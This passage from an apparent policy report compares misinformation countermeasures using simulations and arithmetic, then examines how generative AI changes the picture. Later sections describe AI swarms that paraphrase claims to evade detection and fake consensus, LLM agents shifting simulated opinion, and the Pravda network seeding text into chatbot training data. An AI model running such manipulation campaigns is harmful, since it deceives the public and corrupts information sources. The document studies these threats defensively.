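India's February 2026 rules, which also shortened removal deadlines, require visible labels on realistic synthetic media. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answers. Indicator also lists California, South Korea and Vietnam among the places where labelling rules have been approved or are about to take effect.

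### Labels at upload and labels added later

A platform can label AI-generated media at upload, before anyone views it, if the uploader discloses the use of AI or the file still carries a signal of it. This is possible because nobody has to decide whether the claim is true. A warning label normally has to wait for someone to notice the post and check it. An AI label that depends on a user's report or a later scan can be just as slow.

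A label added a day after the post misses half the views of a fake whose views halve every day, and nearly all the views of a typical tweet. Meta's staff decided against labelling the fake video of Haifa for this reason.

The audits don't measure how often platforms apply labels at upload. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked their test posts after 24 hours, so a label that took 20 hours to appear counted the same as one applied at upload. Platforms could settle this by publishing the time they added each label.

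The fastest labels are also the easiest for deceivers to avoid, because they rely on the uploader's honesty or on signals that the file may have lost. China requires uploaders to choose a category before publishing, but someone posting a fake can pick the wrong one. Labelling such posts correctly then depends on detectors, user reports or fact-checkers, so the fakes that most need an early label are the most likely to be labelled late or never.

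## The measures compared on the same falsehood

An AI label can be in place before anyone sees a post, but it barely changes what people share. Takedowns stop a post completely, though usually after most people who would share it have done so. To compare these measures, researchers have to apply them to the same falsehood and work out how much spread each prevents. Two simulations fitted to Twitter data do this for some measures, and simple arithmetic can extend the comparison to others.

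### Prompts, prebunking and notes on one network

Furutani and colleagues ran their simulation on 14,991 Twitter users joined by about 4.3 million follower links. Each user had shared at least ten links to news sources in June 2017, including at least one to a low-credibility source. The researchers based each user's susceptibility on the proportion of that user's links that went to low-credibility sources.

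The falsehood starts with the most-followed user who shared only low-credibility links. When an account shares it, each follower's chance of accepting it and passing it on is the falsehood's contagiousness, 0.026, multiplied by the follower's susceptibility. That chance is 2.6% for a follower who shares only low-credibility links and 1.3% for one who does so half the time. Each sharer gets one try with each follower, and a successful try takes four hours on average. Furutani's team chose these values to match the average growth over the first 48 hours of 288 large cascades from October 2010.

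The strength of each measure comes from survey experiments that asked people how willing they were to share false posts:

| Measure | Cut in willingness to share | Users affected | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 14.3% | Everyone | Before the falsehood spreads |
| Prebunking | 20.4% | 20% of users | Before the falsehood spreads |
| Added context, such as a Community Note | 34.2% | Everyone who has not yet shared | At 80% of the spread expected without it |

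The 20% figure for prebunking is based on the share of people in the YouTube campaign who watched at least 30 seconds of the video.

Each measure alone reduced prevalence, the share of users who ended up with the falsehood, by only about 5–10%. Given the values in the table, prebunking a fifth of users lowers average susceptibility by about 4%, and a note that arrives after 80% of the spread can affect only the last fifth. The prompt reaches everyone from the start, but the falsehood is too contagious for a 14.3% cut to matter much. In the final-size equation, a prompt of this strength reduces spread by 5–10% when R is between about 2.2 and 2.8.

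All three measures together reduced prevalence by about 18%. Making each one ten percentage points stronger raised the reduction to about 25%. Prebunking 30% of users and adding notes at 70% of the expected spread also raised it to about 25%. Combining these changes with the stronger measures raised it to about 30%.

Furutani's team also tested which users to prebunk. Choosing those with the most followers worked best, but at realistic strengths of prebunking the choice made hardly any difference. Prebunking the users around the source, as health workers might vaccinate the contacts of an infected person, had very little effect. A prebunked user is still about 80% as likely as before to accept the falsehood, so it can still spread past them.

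These results may be too favourable, because what people say in surveys can differ from what they do. In live trials on Facebook and Twitter, accuracy reminders cut the sharing of misinformation by 2.6% to 6.3%, rather than 14.3%. The simulation also assumes that each measure works equally well on people who have already received the others. It is good evidence that prompts, prebunking and notes are weak at their current strength, but it does not show that other measures are stronger, because it does not include takedowns, bans or a second-source rule.

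### Removal, bans and nudges during the 2020 election

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) compared platform measures with user measures in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They took 10.5 million Twitter posts about false or misleading claims from the 2020 American election and divided them into 454 events, each a burst of rapid growth and decline. In their model, the number of posts in each five-minute interval depends on virality, which rises with the follower counts of recent posters and fades as attention moves elsewhere. The researchers fitted the model to each event separately, then simulated the events again with different measures in place.

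| Measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about the claim after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove everything about the claim after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Reduce virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 5% | 15.2% |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 20% | 40.3% |
| Nudge that cuts sharing by 40% | 55.6% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false claims | 12.7% |

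Removing every post after four hours had the same effect as a nudge that cut sharing by 40%, a far larger cut than any prompt tested on a live platform has produced. But the removal figures are for a platform that catches every false claim. If it catches one event in five and those events are of average size, removal after 30 minutes prevents about 19% of all posts, which is fewer than a nudge that cuts sharing by 10% would prevent. To match that nudge, the platform would have to catch 28% of events within half an hour or 47% within four hours.

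A 10% reduction in virality did nearly as much as deleting everything because virality is an exponent in the model. If virality has raised posting to 100 times the baseline, cutting it by 10% lowers posting to 100^0.9, or about 63 times the baseline, which in turn lowers posting in later intervals. A platform that showed a post to 10% fewer people should expect much less than a 45% reduction.

The evidence on bans is harder to interpret. Bak-Coleman's team estimated that removing 1,504 accounts that were no longer available in early 2021 would have cut posts by 30%, but gave a credible interval of 10.2% to 22.7%. The estimate falls outside the interval, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. Also banning unverified accounts had a pronounced effect only when the rule covered everyone with more than about 10,000 followers, which meant removing a great many people.

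A modest package reduced posts by 53.3%. It combined a 10% nudge, bans, a 10% cut in virality for 5% of events after two hours, and removal of a fifth of those events after four hours. Since the last two measures applied to so few events, the nudge and the bans must have accounted for nearly all of the reduction. A more aggressive package reduced posts by 63.0%.

### Why nudges look strong in one simulation and weak in the other

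A 10% nudge reduced spread by 26% in Bak-Coleman and colleagues' simulation, while a 14.3% prompt reduced it by no more than about 10% in Furutani and colleagues'. The difference is probably mainly due to how a falsehood stops spreading in each model. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' election model, attention fades and the event ends even if many people have never seen the claim. Each early share a nudge prevents also prevents the later shares that would have followed from it, so the effect grows.

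In Furutani and colleagues' model, attention doesn't fade. The falsehood spreads until it has been sent along every link from everyone who accepted it, and a user who turns down one copy may accept another from someone else. The election model has no network, so it doesn't represent whether the same person receives several copies. People stop paying attention to real falsehoods but also see them repeatedly, so a real prompt's overall effect could be larger or smaller than its effect on a single decision to share.

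### Whether to block or to clarify

*To Shut Them Up or to Clarify* (Wen, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of stopping rumours, silencing influential people and spreading the truth, using a mathematical model run on real social networks. In the model, blocking the best-connected users worked well only in the early stage, whereas spreading the truth was effective in the long run.

Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Restrain malicious attack propagation*, assume that blocked users never pass on the rumour and that anyone who comes to believe the truth believes it permanently. Blocking well-connected people helps most at the start because they tend to hear a rumour early. Blocking about 30% of users almost stopped the rumour, but the researchers considered blocking that many unrealistic on a large platform.

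The truth entered the model three steps after the rumour. It reduced the final number of believers but barely lowered the peak number, because the rumour had spread so fast by then. Using both measures at half strength reduced both numbers, while using either measure alone at full strength reduced only one. The peak may matter most for a false report of a bank collapse, since people can withdraw their money before they hear the correction. For a false health claim that circulates for years, the final number is probably the better guide.

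Another model seems to support the opposite order. *The Web of False Information* (Zannettou, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2018) summarises work by He and others, who used data from Digg to look for the way to contain a rumour by a deadline with the fewest resources. They found that spreading the truth played a significant role at the start, and that blocking should be used heavily only as the deadline approached.

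Wen and colleagues measured when each method shows its effect, while He's team worked out when to spend money on it. Money spent early on spreading the truth has more effect because people can keep passing it on. Blocking works at once, so a planner who cares only about the result at the deadline can put it off, but a platform that wants to limit exposure before then has no reason to wait.

Boots (2026), in *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation*, also found that a combination of prebunking, rapid correction and help from trusted third parties worked best overall. The simulations used six kinds of artificial network and were not calibrated to a real event.

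### Break-even times for a single post

A simpler comparison starts with one false post that nobody's followers reshare in turn. Suppose its shares arrive with a half-life of 79.5 minutes, the figure for a typical tweet's views. Removing it after T minutes then prevents a share of

2^(−T/79.5)

of everything it would have drawn. A prompt that cuts sharing by 14.3% from the start prevents 14.3%. The two are equal when T is about 223 minutes, or 3.7 hours. A takedown before then prevents more than the prompt, and a later one prevents less.

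A note that cuts sharing by 34.2% from the moment it appears prevents 0.342 × 2^(−T/79.5), so it has to appear within about 100 minutes to match the prompt. Weaker prompts are easier to beat:

| Prompt's effect on sharing | Takedown matches it at | Note matches it at |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3% (surveys) | 3.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 6.3% (Twitter users who saw the ads) | 5.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 2.6% (Facebook, first hour after a reminder) | 7.0 hours | 4.9 hours |

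Measured delays are much longer than any of these. Community Notes typically take most of a day, and TikTok, the fastest of the five audited platforms, took six days on average to remove illegal content. So for an ordinary post, even the weakest of these prompts prevents more spread than a typical takedown or note, provided it is on screen when people decide whether to share.

If one user in seven always followed the second-source rule and the others ignored it, the rule would prevent about as many early shares as the prompt that reduces sharing by 14.3%.

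Starting early also matters in more elaborate models. *Modelling and Evaluating Early-Stage Interventions for Mitigating Misinformation Spread* (2026) simulates prebunking, AI detection with labels, and fast fact-checking together. Deploying all three within an hour instead of after six hours reduced the number of active spreaders by 45–55% and total exposure by 16–33%.

### What resharing changes

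Resharing makes the comparison much less favourable to prompts, provided that the platform can remove every copy. If each sharer's new recruits arrive with the same half-life of 79.5 minutes and R is below 1, removing every copy after T minutes prevents a share of

R × 2^(−(1 − R)T/79.5)

of all sharers. The whole cascade now has a half-life of 79.5/(1 − R) minutes, which is about 13 hours when R is 0.9, because each reshare starts the clock again for a new audience.

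When R is above 1, the falsehood grows until it runs short of new people to reach. The last two rows below assume that the falsehood starts with one person in a population of a million, that contacts are random, and that its growth follows the average course.

| How the falsehood spreads | Prevented by 14.3% prompt | Every copy removed after 4 hours | After 10 hours | After 15 hours | Removal matches the prompt at |
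|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One post, no further resharing | 14% | 12% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 3.7 hours |
| R = 0.9 | 56% | 73% | 53% | 41% | 9 hours |
| R = 1.5 | 30% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 51 hours |
| R = 3 | 4% | Over 99% | 95% | 16% | 17 hours |

The prompt does best when R is 0.9. It lowers R to 0.77, which shrinks the average cascade from 10 sharers to 4.4. A note added to every copy would have to appear within 5.6 hours to do as well.

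The same prompt barely helps against a very contagious falsehood. When R is 3, the average person receives enough copies to be persuaded about 2.8 times over. The prompt lowers that to 2.3, so the share of people who escape rises only from 6% to 10%. The gain is small because most people who hold back once will give in to a later copy.

A complete takedown doesn't have this weakness, but it has to come in time. With an R of 3, about 5% of the population has shared the falsehood after ten hours and 79% after 15, so a platform that waits until hour 15 instead of acting at hour ten loses nearly all the benefit. The platform has even less time if a popular page gives the falsehood 1,000 sharers at the outset, because it then reaches 5% in about three and a half hours.

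All of this depends on removing the copies. When R is above 1, a platform that deletes the first upload prevents almost nothing if hundreds of copies keep spreading.

At an R of 3, the prompt prevents only 4% of sharing on its own, but it can make a takedown much more effective by slowing the spread. Ten hours after the start, about 6,000 people have shared the falsehood with the prompt in place, compared with about 49,000 without it. If the platform removes every copy at that point, the total is almost 90% lower with the prompt than without it.

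### Eighteen per cent or 95 per cent

The arithmetic for a single post conflicts with Truong and colleagues' takedown simulation. By the arithmetic, removing the post at a random time, an average of nine hours after posting, prevents about 18% of the spread. In their simulation, removal with the same average delay prevents at least 95%.

Part of the gap arises because deleting a message in the simulation removes it from every feed at once, including those of people who received it through a reshare, while the single-post calculation has no reshares to remove. With an R of 0.9 and the same random delay, removing all copies at once reduces the number of sharers by about 61% instead of 18%.

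Most of the rest probably comes from how long messages last. In the simulation, removing messages after an average of a month still reduces their prevalence, so they must circulate for weeks, whereas most tweets stop circulating within a day. The single-post formula would give 95% at a mean delay of nine hours only if posts had a half-life of about five days. The simulation's one-day steps also make short delays look more effective than they would be in practice.

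Bak-Coleman and colleagues' results offer a way to choose between these numbers, because they come from real events on Twitter. Removing everything after 30 minutes prevented 93.8% of posts, and removing everything after four hours prevented 55.6%. A half-life of about five hours fits both figures well. With that half-life, removal after a random delay averaging nine hours would prevent about 44%.

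That is a reasonable middle estimate for a viral political claim if the platform finds every post about it. The 18% figure suits an ordinary post that few people reshare. The 95% figure suits material that keeps circulating for days, such as a pirated film. The simulation was designed for illegal content of that kind, not for breaking news.

### Which measure prevents the most

For falsehoods that are dying out, the best measure is one that is already in place before the first share. At an R of 0.9, even a prompt as weak as Facebook's reminders would reduce the number of sharers by 19% if it applied to every decision to share, while removing every copy after a random delay averaging six days would reduce it by about 10%.

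For falsehoods with an R well above 1, a fast and complete takedown prevents far more spread than any prompt that researchers have tested. A strong limit on reach can do nearly as well and is easier to reverse. The second-source rule is the only user measure that could work about as well. But when R is 3, about two-thirds of people would have to follow it consistently, and Zehmakan and colleagues assumed that everyone would.

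Platforms have their clearest advantage when someone uploads a known fake again. If software recognises the file, the platform can block it or attach an existing note without the usual long delay. A note that cuts sharing by 34.2% from the first view would reduce an R of 1.5 to 0.99, just low enough to stop growth. For a new fake that nobody has checked, only prompts, forwarding caps, automatic circuit breakers and people's own habits can act in the first hour, because they don't require a verdict.

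A platform that misses most falsehoods gains more from a general measure than from a targeted one. In the election simulation, a 10% nudge applied to everything prevented more than near-immediate removal of one event in five would. The nudge also slows some true posts, and none of these simulations accounts for that harm.

No published trial has compared these measures on the same falsehoods on a live platform. Researchers have tested prompts in randomised trials and estimated the effect of notes from matched posts. The figures for takedowns come from simulations, and nobody has measured the second-source rule in use. Truong and colleagues leave comparing takedowns with other measures to future research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that in the ideal test, Twitter would adopt their recommended policies in some places and not in others. They considered this impractical because Twitter would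 have to rewrite its rules and hire fact-checkers at their request, and they thought it unethical to try before other scientists had examined their results.

A platform could compare removal, reach limits and notes by randomly assigning one of them to each newly detected falsehood and counting everyone who saw any copy. Prompts and the second-source rule have to be in place before anyone detects a falsehood, so testing them would mean comparing whole regions. The prompt trials randomised individual users, which measures changes in individual behaviour but would miss most of the effect on how far a falsehood spreads, because people who see a prompt share with people who don't.

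## What changes when AI systems produce the content at scale

The comparison so far has covered a single falsehood spreading between real people. Generative AI makes falsehoods easy to produce, so more of them can circulate at once. It can also produce many versions of the same falsehood, with different footage, wording or languages, and run automated accounts that pose as people and spread it. Recommendation systems, which predate generative AI, can then show the falsehood to users who don't follow any of the accounts that shared it.

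These four changes weaken some measures and leave others alone:

| Measure | More falsehoods | Many versions | Automated accounts | Recommended to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-source rule | Blocks the same share | Two versions can look like two sources | Fake contacts can supply the second source | Works if recommended posts don't count as sources |
| Looking a claim up | Takes more time | One search can cover many versions | Fake websites can repeat the claim | No change |
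| Accuracy prompt | No change | No change | Doesn't affect software | Lowers resharing, not recommended views |
| Forwarding cap | No change | No change | Each extra account gets its own allowance | Little effect |
| Community Note | Fewer posts get one | Each version may need its own | Fake raters could skew the ratings | Lowers views less than reposts |
| AI label | No change if automatic | Depends on the signals in each file | Doesn't affect software | Stays on the post |
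| Takedown | Reviewers reach a smaller share | Missed versions keep spreading | Works on their posts | Stops all views |
| Reach limit | No change if automatic | Missed versions keep spreading | Works on their posts | Works directly |
| Account ban | Stops an account's later posts | Stops an account's later versions | Works until new accounts appear | Stops an account's later posts |

### AI-generated falsehoods on X

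AI-generated content accounted for a small share of the misleading posts that X users corrected in 2023 and 2024. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 posts with at least one Community Note that raters had found helpful. Notes on 7.3% of these posts referred to AI-generated content.

These AI posts were more likely to go viral. After adjustment for topic, tone, media type and the size of the author's following, they received 15.9% more reposts and 12.3% more views than other misleading posts, so reposts per view were only about 3% higher. A slightly more contagious falsehood can produce a 16% gap in reposts. If R, the average number of new sharers each sharer produces, rises from 0.90 to 0.914, the average cascade grows from 10 sharers to 11.6.

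The AI posts were also less believable. An AI model gave 77% of them its lowest rating for believability, compared with 62% of the other posts, and human coders who checked a sample largely agreed with its ratings. AI posts were nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment, so some people may have shared them for fun. Accuracy prompts work best on claims that already look false, so they should help with posts like these, but they may not deter someone who is sharing a joke.

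Misleading AI posts tended to come from smaller accounts, although these still averaged 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for accounts that shared other misleading posts. The accounts sharing AI posts averaged 1.4 such posts each, compared with 2.4 misleading posts for the other accounts. A rule that bans accounts after three false claims would therefore probably catch fewer of the people who post AI fakes.

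The data exclude fakes that never received a helpful note, which may include the most convincing ones. The data also end in January 2025, before the large improvements in AI-generated video.

### More falsehoods than reviewers can check

If a platform's reviewers can handle only so many posts, they reach a smaller fraction of falsehoods as the number of falsehoods rises. With a half-life of 79.5 minutes, removing a single post after an hour prevents about 59% of its shares, provided nobody reshares it further. If reviewers remove a fraction c of equally popular false posts after an hour, they prevent 0.59c of all the sharing. A prompt that cuts sharing by 14.3% on every post prevents more than that when c is below 0.143/0.593, or about 24%.

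For example, if 1,000 false posts appear in a day and reviewers reach 500 of them within an hour, takedowns prevent about 30% of the sharing, compared with 14.3% for the prompt. If AI raises the number of false posts to 5,000 and reviewers still reach 500, takedowns prevent 6%. The prompt still prevents the same percentage because it needs no reviewers.

The 24% threshold changes considerably when people reshare the posts:

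| How each falsehood spreads | Prevented by 14.3% prompt | Prevented by removing every copy after an hour | Share of falsehoods that reviewers must reach to match the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further resharing | 14% | 59% | 24% |
| R = 0.9 | 56% | 85% | 66% |
| R = 1.5 | 30% | Over 99% | 30% |
| R = 3 | 4% | Over 99% | 4% |

Takedowns remain the better choice against very contagious falsehoods even when reviewers miss most of them, because the prompt barely affects such falsehoods. The share of posts that reviewers must reach for takedowns to work better also depends on the prompt. If the prompt cuts sharing by only 2.6%, as Facebook's reminders did in their first hour, reviewers need to reach only 4% of posts that nobody reshares further.

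A backlog makes takedowns slower as well as rarer. If 1,200 posts a day need review and reviewers handle 1,000, the queue grows by 200 a day. After ten days, 2,000 posts are waiting, and a new one waits two days if reviewers take them in order. By then a typical tweet has received nearly all its views. Reviewers would do better to skip old posts and start with the ones spreading fastest.

Reviewers can also make up for limited capacity by choosing the right posts to check. If 5% of false posts attract 80% of the sharing, and reviewers remove those posts within an hour, they prevent about 47% of the total sharing of false posts. Recognising those posts so early is difficult, but an automatic circuit breaker could help.

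Community Notes have a similar bottleneck, since AI can draft a note in seconds but people still have to rate it. People can apply the second-source rule without waiting for a review, but if it blocks the same share of falsehoods as before and ten times as many circulate, ten times as many will get through.

### Many versions of one falsehood

Variation weakens the platforms' biggest advantage, their ability to recognise a file they have already checked. If every new share carries a slightly different version, and software recognises and blocks a fraction m of these versions, then R, the average number of new shares each share leads to, falls to (1 − m)R. If R is 3, blocking 60% of versions lowers it to 1.2 and the falsehood keeps growing, while blocking 70% lowers it to 0.9 and growth stops.

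If the platform instead has to remove each version separately, some stay up for a long time. With a mean delay of six days, the last of 100 versions comes down after about 31 days on average, compared with 18 days for the last of ten. Individual versions don't take longer to remove than before, but the falsehood stays available until the last one is gone.

A platform could get around this by matching claims instead of files. Software would look for posts asserting that a coup has taken place in France, whatever footage they use, and apply an existing verdict to them. It would have to distinguish them from posts that debunk the claim, or it would put warnings on corrections too.

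Different versions also make the second-source rule less reliable. Two clips that show an invented coup from different angles look like footage from two witnesses, while two copies of one clip are easy to recognize as duplicates.

One correction can cover many versions of a falsehood if it addresses the claim they share. Warning people about AI in general seems to work less well. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments in which 1,223 people read a misleading article written by AI. An advance warning about AI as a source made people trust AI-generated information less, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Debunking the content afterwards did reduce that influence, and only the warning and debunking together removed it entirely. Because the warning was about the source, the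 result is not evidence against prebunking that teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques.

### Fake contacts and the second-source rule

The second-source rule relies on contacts being independent, so anyone who controls several accounts can defeat it. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) warns that accepting information because it comes from multiple sources is risky online, where the sources may be neither authentic nor independent.

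Take a person with 100 contacts, and suppose that each one independently has a probability p of being a fake account that is spreading the claim. The chance of hearing it from at least two of them is

1 − (1 − p)^100 − 100p(1 − p)^99.

| Probability that a contact is fake and spreading the claim | At least one fake source | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
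| 1% | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 5% | Over 99% | 96% | 88% |

When fake contacts are rare, the chance of having two rises roughly with the square of the share of contacts that are fake. If that share grows tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the rule of waiting for two sources fails more than 50 times as often. Waiting for a third source lowers the risk of failure at 1% from 26% to 8%, but it also holds back more true news.

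The column for one fake source matters because the other source can be a real person. If a friend has already believed and shared the falsehood, one fake contact completes the pair. At a probability of 1%, that happens 63% of the time.

It is also optimistic to assume that fake contacts are independent, since someone who accepts one fake account may well accept others from the same network. Suppose people have an average of 0.1 fake contacts, as in the first row, but fake accounts always come in pairs. About 5% of people then have two, ten times as many as when the accounts are independent. The proof that supported the rule in the 2023 simulation has the same weakness, because it assumes that the falsehood starts in only two communities.

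People can't rely on writing style to tell which of their contacts are real. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people compared real Reddit conversations with AI-generated ones on the same topic, and mistook the AI version for the human one 39% of the time. They did worst with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, choosing correctly in 56% of cases. Newer models may be harder to detect, and users of a real feed don't have a genuine conversation to compare with the fake one.

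### Simulated infiltration and flooding

Fake accounts do more damage by getting people to follow them than by posting more, according to *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2023). Its simulation is much like the one used to study takedowns, with the same number of genuine users, but adds about 500 fake accounts that post only worthless messages.

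The researchers varied infiltration (the chance that a genuine user follows any given fake account), flooding (how much more exposure fake messages get than genuine ones), and how appealing the fake messages are. They then compared the average quality of messages in genuine users' feeds with the average on a platform that had no fake accounts.

| Tactic | Quality remaining |
|---|---|
| 10% infiltration | Less than half |
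| 32 times the exposure | Less than 70% |
| Every fake message irresistible | About 70% |
| 10% infiltration and 32 times the exposure | 40% |
| 10% infiltration and irresistible messages | 40% |
| All three | 30% |

The tests of exposure and appeal on their own used 1% infiltration, which caused part of the loss in those rows. An infiltration of 10% is extreme, since the average user then follows about 50 fake accounts alongside 180 genuine ones. At 1%, the average user follows five fake accounts. That would still defeat the second-source rule, because if all the fake accounts pushed the same claim, 96% of users would hear it from at least two of them.

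Aiming fake accounts at the most-followed users did less overall damage than spreading them at random. The worthless messages piled up in the same few feeds, where they competed with one another, and most other users were left relatively untouched. This suggests that platforms shouldn't focus only on protecting celebrities and other prominent users.

In the simulation, a user can reshare a message after seeing it once, so the results don't show what would happen if users waited for a second source. They do support measures that make it harder for fake accounts to gain followers. Truong, Lou and colleagues suggest asking accounts that post at very high rates to prove that a human runs them.

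*Modeling the Dynamics of Misinformation Spread* (Jain and Achuthan, 2025) estimates that generative AI increases the spread of a rumour by 5.7% to 37.8%, depending on the scenario. The scenario made a much larger difference than AI did. In the basic model, without AI, the forwarding rate ranged from 1.5% for accurate content to 56.5% for emotional content. Because the equations assume that AI influences spread, the model can show what such an influence would do, but it can't establish that AI has it.

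### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, work towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. Accounts in a swarm can promote the same claim in different words and at different times, which can make it look as if people who don't know each other agree.

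*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 80 coordinated AI agents among 200 simulated people argued against the majority view for 50 rounds of discussion. The share of simulated people opposed to capitalism rose from 2.0% to 35.2%, and the share opposed to abortion rose from 7.5% to 20.0%. Opposition to feminism rose by only half a percentage point.

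In further tests on abortion, groups of five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but groups of 40 did. When the researchers removed 80 agents after ten rounds, opinion went most of the way back, but when they did so after 30 rounds, much of the shift remained. If real discussions behave this way, a platform that bans a swarm late will stop its posts but leave much of its influence in place. However, AI models played the people in this simulation, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than humans. The researchers also measured opinion, not belief in a particular false event.

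Swarms with all these abilities are mostly a projection, and known campaigns have been simpler. Schroeder and colleagues cite AI-generated fakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network. That network copies articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human readers, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train chatbots on it. This is a problem for anyone who checks claims with a chatbot, because the same article on hundreds of sites can look like wide agreement. In NPR's test, however, chatbots debunked most of the foreign propaganda.

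The French coup video and the fake footage of Haifa, both from 2025, came from a few accounts, not a swarm.

### Feeds that reach strangers

Prompts and forwarding caps act on sharing, so they can't directly reduce the views that come from recommendations. Suppose that half of a falsehood's views come from recommendations and would occur whatever users share. A prompt that cuts sharing by 14.3% then prevents only about 7% of views. Reviewers who remove posts after an hour would need to reach only 12% of them to prevent as many views, instead of the 24% needed if all views depended on sharing. Recommendation systems often respond to sharing, however, so the prompt would probably do somewhat better.

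Notes have the same limitation, since they reduce reposts much more than views. Reach limits can reduce views directly, because the platform can stop recommending a post without users having to change their behavior. A circuit breaker would have to count views, since one that counted reshares could miss a video that spreads mainly through recommendations.

The simulation by He and colleagues also suggests that visibility can matter more than the number of accounts. With one AI agent among 50 simulated people, the share who agreed with it rose from 10.4% when nobody could see its posts to 23.4% when half could and 42.9% when everyone could.

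Recommendations are a poor second source because they show people more of what they have just watched, which is also what makes them convenient. After someone watches a fake video, the system can easily show them another version of it. The second video appears because the person watched the first, so it provides no independent evidence that the event happened.

### The argument that attention limits the harm

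Some researchers expect AI to change much less than this implies. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that the supply of falsehoods never limited their spread. Misinformation was already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it, and a small group of very active users consumed most. People's attention is limited, so most additional falsehoods will go unnoticed. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content for misinformation to outweigh it.

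After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI had mattered far less than many people predicted. Persuading large numbers of voters is hard with any technology. One campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. People who want to deceive also have easier methods than AI, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph.

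The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 fits this argument. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They use the campaign to illustrate the limits of human-run operations, which AI could help overcome. But if the main obstacle was reaching people outside a small audience, more posts would not have removed it.

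Demand also matters for platform measures. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) describes cutting the supply of misleading information as only a partial solution while demand for it stays the same. Consistent with this, Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation halved the number of posts but did not halve engagement.

One reply is that limited attention caps how much people see but not the proportion of it that is false. In the simulation by Truong, Lou and colleagues, every feed holds 15 messages, so each fake message displaces a genuine one. Another reply is that the argument deals mainly with the quantity and quality of content, whereas fake accounts and recommendations change who sees it. If attention is what limits the spread of falsehoods, a tool that helps deceivers gain followers is more dangerous than one that helps them write more posts.

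Simon and Altay allow that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available, but they doubt that it would outperform other content even there. Information can be this scarce in the first hours after a supposed disaster or coup, when journalists and fact-checkers have published little. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. There is less research on places such as Burkina Faso, where the coup video originated, but Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) discuss the risks for Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*.

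Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated falsehoods on X were reposted more than other falsehoods, but AI posts could have taken attention from older kinds of misinformation without increasing the total spread. Platforms could test this by measuring total views of known falsehoods over time, including those that never received a note.

The attention argument is convincing about volume. It also makes the review problem look more manageable, because a platform can safely ignore falsehoods that nobody sees. It is much less reassuring about fake accounts, because a few of them among a person's contacts can defeat the second-source rule without producing much content.

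### Which personal measures need a platform's help

Waiting before sharing, or deciding not to share, doesn't depend on anyone else being honest. Looking a claim up works only if the websites a person finds are independent of one another. Correcting a contact can change the contact's mind only if the contact is a person, although a reply to an automated account may still help others who read it. The second-source rule has the strictest conditions, because its sources must be both real and independent.

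Sources can be honest without being independent. Two real friends who honestly report the same fake video provide only one piece of evidence. People can check for this themselves by asking each friend where the information came from, and they can avoid most fake accounts by counting only contacts they know offline. The drawback is that they ignore many genuine sources and learn of real events later.

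People need the platform's help to identify fakes among contacts they know only online, and even imperfect help could be valuable. If account verification removed 90% of fake contacts in the earlier example, the probability that a contact is fake would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of hearing the claim from two fakes would fall from 26% to 0.5%, a 98% reduction.

Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising defences, but they warn that millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the checks from time to time, and charging a small fee that would make large networks of fake accounts expensive.

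Another proposal is an optional "AI shield" that would label posts that probably come from a swarm of AI-run accounts and let users hide them. Users would decide whether to turn the shield on, but the platform would have to detect the swarm. The platform could look for accounts that act together instead of judging whether their claims are true, but genuine protest movements can also look coordinated. A swarm could also file false reports to make the shield hide its opponents.

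Platforms can remove automated accounts in large numbers, as Twitter seems to have done with those spreading false cancer claims. But fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue, so Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will look hard enough for them voluntarily. They recommend that platforms publish independently audited figures for automated traffic.
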